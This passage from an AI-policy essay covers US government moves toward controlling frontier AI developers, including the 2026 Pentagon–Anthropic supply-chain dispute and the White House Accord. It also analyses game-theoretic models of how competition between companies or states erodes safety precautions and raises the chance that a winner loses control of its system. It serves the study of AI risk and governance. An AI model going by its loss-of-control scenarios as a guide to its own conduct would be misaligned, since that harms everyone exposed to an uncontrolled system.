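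In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a crash programme that sounded like Aschenbrenner's project but was milder in its details. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act system. These measures would have used government money and legal powers to support private developers, without transferring any ownership.

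Other forecasters expected partial government control, which some of them call soft nationalisation. They argued that AI differed from nuclear physics in 1942 because the industry already had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of workers. They also expected officials to worry that a takeover would destroy the competition that had put America ahead. Officials would therefore tighten control gradually, for example by placing inspectors inside companies, requiring approval for large training runs or appointing directors, and would take ownership only if these measures failed.

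A more sceptical view is that the armed forces will mostly remain customers. Electricity, steel, explosives and computers all became essential to military power, but no government made the whole industry behind any of them secret. Armed forces bought the general product and kept only the last steps of production secret. A stealth bomber depends on electricity, but knowing how to build a power station doesn't help anyone copy the bomber. On this view, a general AI model is like electricity, and the secret part is what the Pentagon does with it, such as the classified data it supplies and the weapons it connects to the model.

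The comparison with electricity fits today's models better than it would fit a system that could carry on an intelligence explosion. A rival who steals such a system gets something that can do research, including research on the missing last steps. The largest training runs also depend on a few enormous data centres, which are easier to watch and guard than the electricity industry was. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that governments controlled nearly every stage, partly because enriching uranium was so difficult and so easy to monitor. AI may become more like nuclear weapons in this respect if only a handful of sites can train the best models.

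### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A real conflict tested these forecasts in 2026. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It had a reasonable argument, since a military needs to know that the tools it relies on will work, and voters elect governments, not AI companies, to decide how a country fights.

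MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically kept this label for foreign adversaries, and the label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

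Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled permanently for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also thought the government's actions contradicted one another, because forcing Anthropic to supply its technology would have treated the company as essential to national security, and officials had kept discussing possible uses of its Mythos model. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the Washington Post, reported that in March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

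In the second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's decision on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, but ruled that the second law, a 2018 act on federal purchasing, doesn't require a bad motive. The Pentagon had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted that a refusal during a real operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act did require malicious intent.

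In 2002 Yudkowsky imagined a military project treating an AI's refusal to fight as a fault. The D.C. Circuit has now held that a Pentagon official may treat refusals as a security risk even if the developer means well because, in the majority's view, the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could use the same reasoning against any of them.

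The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but it doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude face legal and practical trouble unless Anthropic wins a further appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's lawyers argue that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

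On 18 November the administration opposed the request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote.

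The most important fact for anyone who expects the government to seize a private project is that Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic and then chose to exclude it instead. This punished the company but gave the government no control over its research, and it deprived the Pentagon of a model that its forces were using. Anthropic stayed private and kept its two restrictions. Officials were behaving like a customer, which fits the sceptical forecast fairly well, although an ordinary customer can't order thousands of other firms to stop dealing with a supplier.

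But the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic with relatively little harm to the military because other developers sold models of similar quality and the leading model changed every few weeks. If a single company were a year ahead and its lead were growing, excluding it would leave the armed forces with inferior AI, and the government would be much more tempted to compel it to cooperate. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how the government would act when developers are closely matched than of how it would act during an intelligence explosion.

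The dispute also gives some idea of how fast courts can work. Lin blocked the first designation after 27 days. If research were moving at ten times its ordinary pace, about nine months' worth of progress would happen in that time, so a ruling that fast may still come soon enough to matter. But the Pentagon's other designation survived, and the argument over it had lasted nearly nine months by late November. A government that acts first and defends itself in court afterwards could control a project throughout the decisive period, even if it eventually loses the case.

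### Review, self-policing and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration relied on cooperation with the other developers, and in some respects with Anthropic too. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities. The order involved the government more in the companies' work, but only shortly before a model's release.

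On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit, one of the companies was Anthropic, which had lost to the Pentagon in court four days earlier. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and after release, keep them from hacking into other systems, and have an internal team check that these controls worked. They also agreed to outside audits and board oversight.

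The Accord comes closer than the June order to what matters in an intelligence explosion, because it covers training. But companies do the monitoring, and nobody can enforce the promises in court. Trump called it self-policing. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, thought the White House had apparently reversed direction since June. In 2026 officials tightened control in some places and relaxed it in others, which fits poorly with the expectation that they would tighten it step by step as AI became more powerful. The most severe measure of the year came out of a contract dispute.

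Five days after the Accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It first met in mid-October. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) says members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Clayton said they had also agreed on a way to ensure companies carry out the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

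An intelligence chief who receives reports from every frontier developer would resolve much of Bostrom's doubt about whether the agencies would notice. So far, though, Clayton seems to have a financial regulator's idea of control. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Hindustan Times reports that he has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), he may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Stockbrokers already have such a body, which makes and enforces rules under the Commission's supervision. It can fine or expel brokers, but it doesn't tell them what to research or take over their firms.

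The Force's report is due in early February 2027. If it recommends a legal duty to report security breaches, that duty would be stronger than anything in the Accord, but it would not cover a company whose research was going very fast without a breach.

Aschenbrenner had expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to help persuade Washington that it needed a national project. When an alarming technical advance came in early December, the first public response was technical advice that officials and companies gave together. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi took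 the statement as a warning about what AI would learn to crack, but he was writing before the details were clear.

His deadline of 2028 hasn't passed, but the developers have not merged, no team has moved to a secure site, and Congress has not approved anything close to the trillions he expected. For his forecast to come true, the US government would have to change course as suddenly as it did over COVID.

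### Talk of nationalisation

The Pentagon dispute prompted executives to discuss nationalisation openly. Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. Tomasik quotes an earlier remark in which Altman expected governments to outspend any private company once they became serious about superhuman AI. His newer forecast fits present spending better. But his company would lose its independence if the government took it over, so he has an interest in predicting that this won't happen, and his forecast shouldn't count for much as evidence.

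Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that companies will be nationalised if they take everybody's office jobs and refuse to help the military. Karp has an interest in saying this, because Palantir sells to the Pentagon. But the route he described doesn't require anyone in government to believe in superintelligence, since voters who have lost their jobs could demand nationalisation.

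Some people on the left already want the government to nationalise AI companies. On 30 October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Four days later, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and describe incoming committee chairs who are eager to investigate AI companies. Congress can use a subpoena to force a company to hand over documents about its unreleased models, and those documents could inform the legislators who would have to authorise a takeover.

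Passing such a law over the president's veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the new Democratic majority would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. One bill already before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, includes confiscation. Heffernan, in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile account, says that companies that break its rules could forfeit their intellectual property and other assets. The bill's purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so a government enforcing it would seize a project to shut it down. By early November neither house had held a hearing on the bill.

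A government could also take ownership of a company for financial reasons. On 1 November, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies while commentators argued about who would pay if the boom collapsed. The government's control would depend largely on the size of its stake. In August 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without asking for a board seat. When it rescued General Motors in 2009, it took a controlling stake of about 61%, but officials let the managers run the business and sold the last shares in 2013. A government that acquired an AI developer in a similar rescue would have the legal power to direct its research. But it would also want its money back, which would give it a reason to keep the company selling its models to the public.

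## How competition lowers precautions: the basic model

A government that took over an AI developer, or bought a share in one, would still have rivals abroad, and any project with rivals has a reason to cut corners on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this incentive. They calculated how much safety each team gives up when every team does what is best for itself, and how this changes with the number of teams, their skill, their hostility to one another and what they know.

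The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that real teams might reach one gradually, each reducing its precautions in response to the others until none would gain by reducing them further.

### The rules of the race

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
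2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI and wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's AI does, and 0 after a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

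The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. When µ is 0.1, the least capable team can beat even the most capable rival by taking no precautions if that rival takes full precautions, but recklessness seldom changes who wins when µ is 10.

Suppose a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team with capability 0.5 chooses 0.2. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the weaker team wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

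### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues began with teams that know no one's capabilities, not even their own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their staff and funding but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

With nothing to tell them apart, all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The chance of that is ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es:

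gain = ε × s × e / µ

The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins:

cost = ε / n

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start at complete safety (s = 1), a team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses 0.005, so it cuts. The gain shrinks as safety falls, because winning with a dangerous AI is worth less. At s = 0.5 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so the teams stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster.

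Each team's expected payoff is then 1/4, since it has a 1/2 chance of winning and its AI has a 1/2 chance of working. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have expected 1/2. Both would therefore welcome an agreement to be careful, but each would have a reason to break it.

Racing doesn't usually drive safety to zero in this model. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that a team that takes no precautions is competing to take over a world that will be worth nothing. It would often do better to accept a lower chance of winning something more valuable. Safety approaches zero only as µ does, because recklessness then determines almost entirely who wins.

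### When teams know their own capability

In the next version, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which happens with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weak teams now take more risks than strong ones. With two teams and µ = 1, a team at 0.1 that moves up by 0.01 by taking more risk raises its chance of winning from 10% to 11%, a relative gain of 10%. A team at 0.9 that does the same goes from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of only about 1%, and because it is much more likely to win, it is also much more likely to face the danger it has added.

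Armstrong and colleagues again set the gain from a small cut equal to its cost:

gain = ε × s × e × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)µⁿ⁻¹)

cost = ε × (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹

Here s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It makes cuts more tempting, because stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety and everyone's scores end up closer together. The solution is

s = x / (en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3 when µ = 1, so its safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3.

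### When everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so it could expect a payoff of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader can be this careful without losing:

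s = Δ / e

For example, a leader with a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win would give it half of 0.4, which is also 0.2.

The margin between the top two teams averages µ/(n + 1). When there are two teams and e = µ = 1, the leader's safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3, the same as when each team knows only its own capability.

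### Numbers, skill, enmity and information

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk no matter how much the teams know about capabilities. When they know nothing, cutting precautions helps a team as much as before, but each team is less likely to win and face the added danger. When capabilities are public, the leader has a smaller lead with five teams than with two.

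Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

Doubling µ makes skill more important and lowers the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to raise µ, because it depends mostly on the technology. At best, people could steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

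Halving enmity also helps in every case, but by different amounts. When everything is public, it doubles the safety that a given margin allows, up to the maximum. When teams know only their own capability, it raises each team's safety by a third. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity, for instance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

The effect of information surprised them. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. They called the danger from knowing more an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true information. When teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own, the race is riskier at µ = 2 but safer at e = 0.5.

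The reason is that when teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and this quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. When all capabilities are public, only the top two teams have to be close. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% if each team knows only its own capability and nearly 10% if both teams' capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended sharing information when skill matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keeping it secret. They added that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

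### How much depends on the assumptions

In the journal version of the paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) write that its lessons depend on whether the results persist in more realistic models. Some results are more robust than others.

**A single prize.** In the model one team wins, and the greater the enmity, the less the other teams get. Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) showed in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose two teams with e = 1, µ = 1 and no knowledge of their capabilities pledge half the prize, and they value a donated dollar at 60 cents. Their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even though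 the winner gives away half its prize. However, the winner might be powerful enough to ignore its promise, as Bova and colleagues acknowledged.

The model assumes that safety only slows a team down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected in *Superintelligence 28* that safety and capability may reinforce each other, particularly if AI systems have to work closely with people for a long time. Customers may also reward careful companies. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and that it was mainly useful for getting people to examine its assumptions and build better models.

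Brundage's objection has less force against precautions that mainly take time, such as testing a model for months before using it for research. The basic model is best read as describing these precautions, and later writers still assume that they slow a team down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the slowdown an "alignment tax". The slowdown is unlikely to be the same for every precaution, though. Some may take almost no time, and a team in a hurry would keep those and drop the slow ones.

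**Agreement about what is safe.** Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. Real developers don't, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Disagreement raises the risk because a team that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions and so be more likely to finish first.

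The basic model leaves out luck. The team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in precautions can decide a close race. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a weaker team win sometimes. Luck made racing less dangerous in most cases, because cutting precautions no longer guaranteed a win. It also weakened the finding that public information is riskier than private information. In their main numerical example, that held only when small leads nearly always decided the race.

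Emery-Xu and colleagues think luck matters less as a project nears its goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so no country could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range was far narrower, and the American government pushed ahead much faster. If AI follows the same pattern, cutting corners will be most tempting shortly before an intelligence explosion.

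Teams in the 2013 model also either know a rival's capability or know that they don't, so they never hold false beliefs about it. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, by 1961 the Americans had 40 and the Soviets had 4. A country can therefore race hard because it overestimates its rival, and accurate information would have made the missile race less intense.

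The model assumes that all teams dislike one another equally. If levels of enmity differ and capabilities are public, the runner-up's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, because the runner-up decides whether to try to overtake. A leader that wouldn't much mind losing still has to be reckless if the runner-up regards the leader's victory as a catastrophe. The leader can gain more by reassuring the runner-up about what it would do after winning than by becoming more tolerant itself. The paper also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

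In the basic model, each team picks its safety level at the start and keeps it. Real developers can respond when a rival lowers its precautions, which makes restraint easier to sustain if they can see what the rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continually but see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly, because the company that breaks it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

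The freedom to change course can also lower safety late in a race, because a team that planned to be careful may abandon its plans once it is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something like this among people playing a simple race game. Teams in the 2013 model cannot decide to stop, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets countries stop, and in one of its scenarios the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe.

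The model has no regulator, and nobody else in it can punish recklessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out about a team's unsafe work and refuse its products. A regulator could go further and set a minimum level of safety.

For the two teams with e = 1, µ = 1 and no knowledge of their capabilities, a rule holding both to complete safety would rule out disaster and double each team's expected payoff. If the rule bound only one team, the unbound team would do best with a safety level of about 0.82 and would win two times out of three. The risk of disaster would still fall from 50% to about 12%. Even the restrained team's expected payoff would rise, from 0.25 to 0.33, because its rival would no longer need to cut safety so deeply.

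That changes if both capabilities are public. Suppose the restrained team leads by 0.1. The rival can then guarantee a win by choosing a safety level just below 0.9, and the leader, which would have won without the rule, gets nothing. The rule cuts the risk of disaster from 90% to about 10%, but a government that imposed it on its own team would make that team lose.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that the White House Accord signed in September won't slow the race between companies, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast each company can go.

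In the model, only the winning team can cause a disaster. But a developer in second place could also lose control of a system, perhaps while testing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this and found that this possibility makes teams less careful. If both teams' precautions count equally in the two-team example, each team's own care does only half as much to protect its prize. The level of safety falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

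The basic result, that competitors choose less safety than they would jointly prefer, holds under most of these changes. The result about information is much less robust, because it can reverse when luck or enmity changes. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured e or µ for any real race.

### Companies and states

In the model, n is the number of teams that draw their capability from the same range. Today n is perhaps five if the competitors are companies and two if they are states, the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, but most of those programmes are not part of n because they had no realistic chance of winning.

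That doesn't necessarily make a race between states safer. If no competitor knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, the risk depends on the number of competitors multiplied by their enmity. This product is two for both five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and two states with an enmity of 1, so at µ = 1 both races have a 50% risk of disaster. Merging companies into national projects reduces the risk only if the number of competitors falls by a larger factor than their enmity rises.

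Leads also differ in size, typically about seven weeks between companies and seven months between the United States and China. Suppose complete safety would delay any project by a year and everyone can see who is ahead. In Gan's illustrative figures, the winning company ends up with four times as much as a loser, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. A company with a seven-week lead could maintain a safety level of only about 18%, while a country with a seven-month lead could maintain about 58%, even at an enmity of 1.

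American companies could use the country's lead over its rivals to take more time for safety only if they all had to follow the same rules. A government could enforce such rules without owning the companies.

Competitors' knowledge falls somewhere between the model's private and public cases. Companies publish test scores for the AI models they sell but keep quiet about the ones they use internally. States are usually more secretive, but they also spy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in its simulated races. Theft can make a race more dangerous in two ways, because the rival learns where the leader stands and also narrows the leader's margin. The ignorance that Armstrong and colleagues saw in 2013 has largely gone, because developers now have a method that improves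 fairly predictably with more computing power. If ignorance makes a race safer, as the model implies, losing it has made racing riskier.

Skill probably matters less in a race between two well-funded companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and buy the same chips than in a race between two countries, one of which can restrict the other's supply of chips. If so, µ would be higher for races between states, and those races would be somewhat safer.

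Enmity (e) is the hardest parameter to compare. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons it might be high: the competitors may already be enemies, or the technology may give its owner so much power that losing is dangerous no matter who wins. They suggest that the American government would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. Both reasons might seem to make e higher for the United States and China than for two companies in California.

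But e measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, so it also depends on how bad the disaster would be. A company that cares only about profit may be ruined as completely by a rival that takes all its customers as by an AI that kills everyone, and its enmity is then close to 1. A government may fear a rival's victory much more than any company does and still think human extinction far worse, so its enmity would be lower than the company's. But if the government expects the disaster to be a serious accident that the country would survive, losing the race could look just as bad, and its enmity would be close to 1.

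## When racing stops being in a country's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that no country could gain by stopping, because its rival would continue and win. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a path to superintelligence. But both countries would suffer if either lost control of its system. Stopping could therefore be in a country's interest, depending on how much its government fears that outcome and whether stopping would make it less likely.

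### A frontrunner and a follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is a preprint from May 2026. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. The paper models two countries, a frontrunner and a follower, that each decide once whether to race or pause. In the model, the winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced and no chance if it paused. One country still wins when both pause, so "pausing" here means building as safely as possible rather than giving up.

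Each country's payoff depends on how the race ends:

- 1 if it wins safely
- 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- −C if anyone loses control, where C is the cost of that disaster

If the frontrunner leads by Δ and both countries make the same choice, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

A country that races while the other pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formula it works like luck, so a lead matters less when σ is larger.

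Take two equally capable countries, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If only one of them races, it wins 82% of the time. The formulas give each country these expected payoffs:

| Cost of disaster | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| C = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each gets 0.28 instead of 0.50. At C = 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so both pause without an agreement. At C = 3, each country wants to do what the other does. Both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to be the only one that pauses. This problem of trust arises for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9.

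With a big lead of Δ = 0.3, the frontrunner wins 95% of the time if both countries race or both pause, so it has little to gain from racing and pauses. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it will do so unless C is above 3.9.

Stopping is easier when luck plays a larger role. With equal countries and σ = 0.2, a joint pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8, and each country pauses regardless of what its rival does once C passes 2.2. Stopping is also easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. At W = 0.7 and the original σ, the two thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

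The paper presents its large values of C as a departure from the 2013 model, but they are really low values of enmity. Rescaling the payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1 gives

enmity = W / (1 + C)

With W = 1, the three rows of the table correspond to enmities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.09. The newer model mainly adds luck and a choice between only two levels of safety.

That two-way choice greatly affects the result. At C = 3, a country whose rival is completely safe loses by taking a 15% risk, but gains slightly by taking a 2% risk, which raises its payoff from 0.500 to 0.506. The rival has the same incentive, so if both could choose any level of safety, they would end up with a 20% risk of disaster. Complete safety would become stable only at a C of 4 or more. The paper uses two options on the grounds that governments make coarse decisions, and it suggests adding a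 middle option in later work. An agreement would therefore need a clear line that both sides can recognise, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, because a promise to "be careful" leaves room for small cuts in safety.

The 15% is also an assumption, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of this kind. Those researchers weren't estimating how much racing adds to the risk, and nobody knows whether a pause would reduce it to zero.

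Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. If they are right, nobody can assume both W = 1 and a small risk. Suppose racing carried a 30% risk and made a country no faster than before. A joint pause between equals would then be stable at a C of just 0.3, and if C were above 3.1, each country would pause whatever the other did.

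### When the rival will deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Here two countries are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy its AI before the other does. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AI works safely, wins a prize V. In the simplest version the second country gets none of the prize, but it suffers the full damage D if the first country's AI goes wrong. With s again the chance that the AI works safely, the payoffs are:

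deploying first = sV − (1 − s)D − I

waiting = −(1 − s)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Suppose s = 0.85, V = 20 and I = 10. If D is 100, deploying first is worth −8 and waiting is worth −15. If D is 1,000, deploying first is worth −143 and waiting is worth −150. Deploying is better by 7 in both cases, even though the country expects to lose by it. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the region, which runs from about 12 to 29 at D = 100 and from about 12 to 188 at D = 1,000.

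Fear of disaster can even speed up the race, because most governments probably trust their own precautions more than a rival's. If a country thinks it has a 0.85 chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 0.80 chance, deploying first seems to cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points. This adds 5 to the expected benefit of going first when D is 100, and 50 when D is 1,000. The cadets and staff at West Point reasoned in much the same way about foreign powers. A country that thought its rival was more careful would instead have a reason to wait.

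In both papers, a disaster would harm both countries. The papers disagree because waiting has different effects in their models. In the pre-emption model, if a country waits, its rival deploys at once, with the same risk. The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys yet, which would be worth 0 in the example, better than −8. In the moratorium model, if a country pauses, its rival may pause too. Even if the rival races, the country that paused still has an 18% chance of winning and building the system safely.

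Without that 18% chance, the same cancellation occurs in the moratorium model. A country facing a rival that races would get −0.15C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing, so it would not stop alone, however large C was. It would stop if it expected its rival to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws a similar contrast with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The countries in the RAND study choose before the race begins, whereas each country in the pre-emption model assumes its opponent will accelerate.

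The two results therefore apply to different stages. The moratorium model is the better guide while a system is still months or years from completion, because governments have time to respond to each other. If a rival is about to deploy and nobody can dissuade it, the pre-emption model fits better. No country has a superintelligence ready to deploy, so the present is closer to the first stage, but an intelligence explosion could shorten the time between the two.

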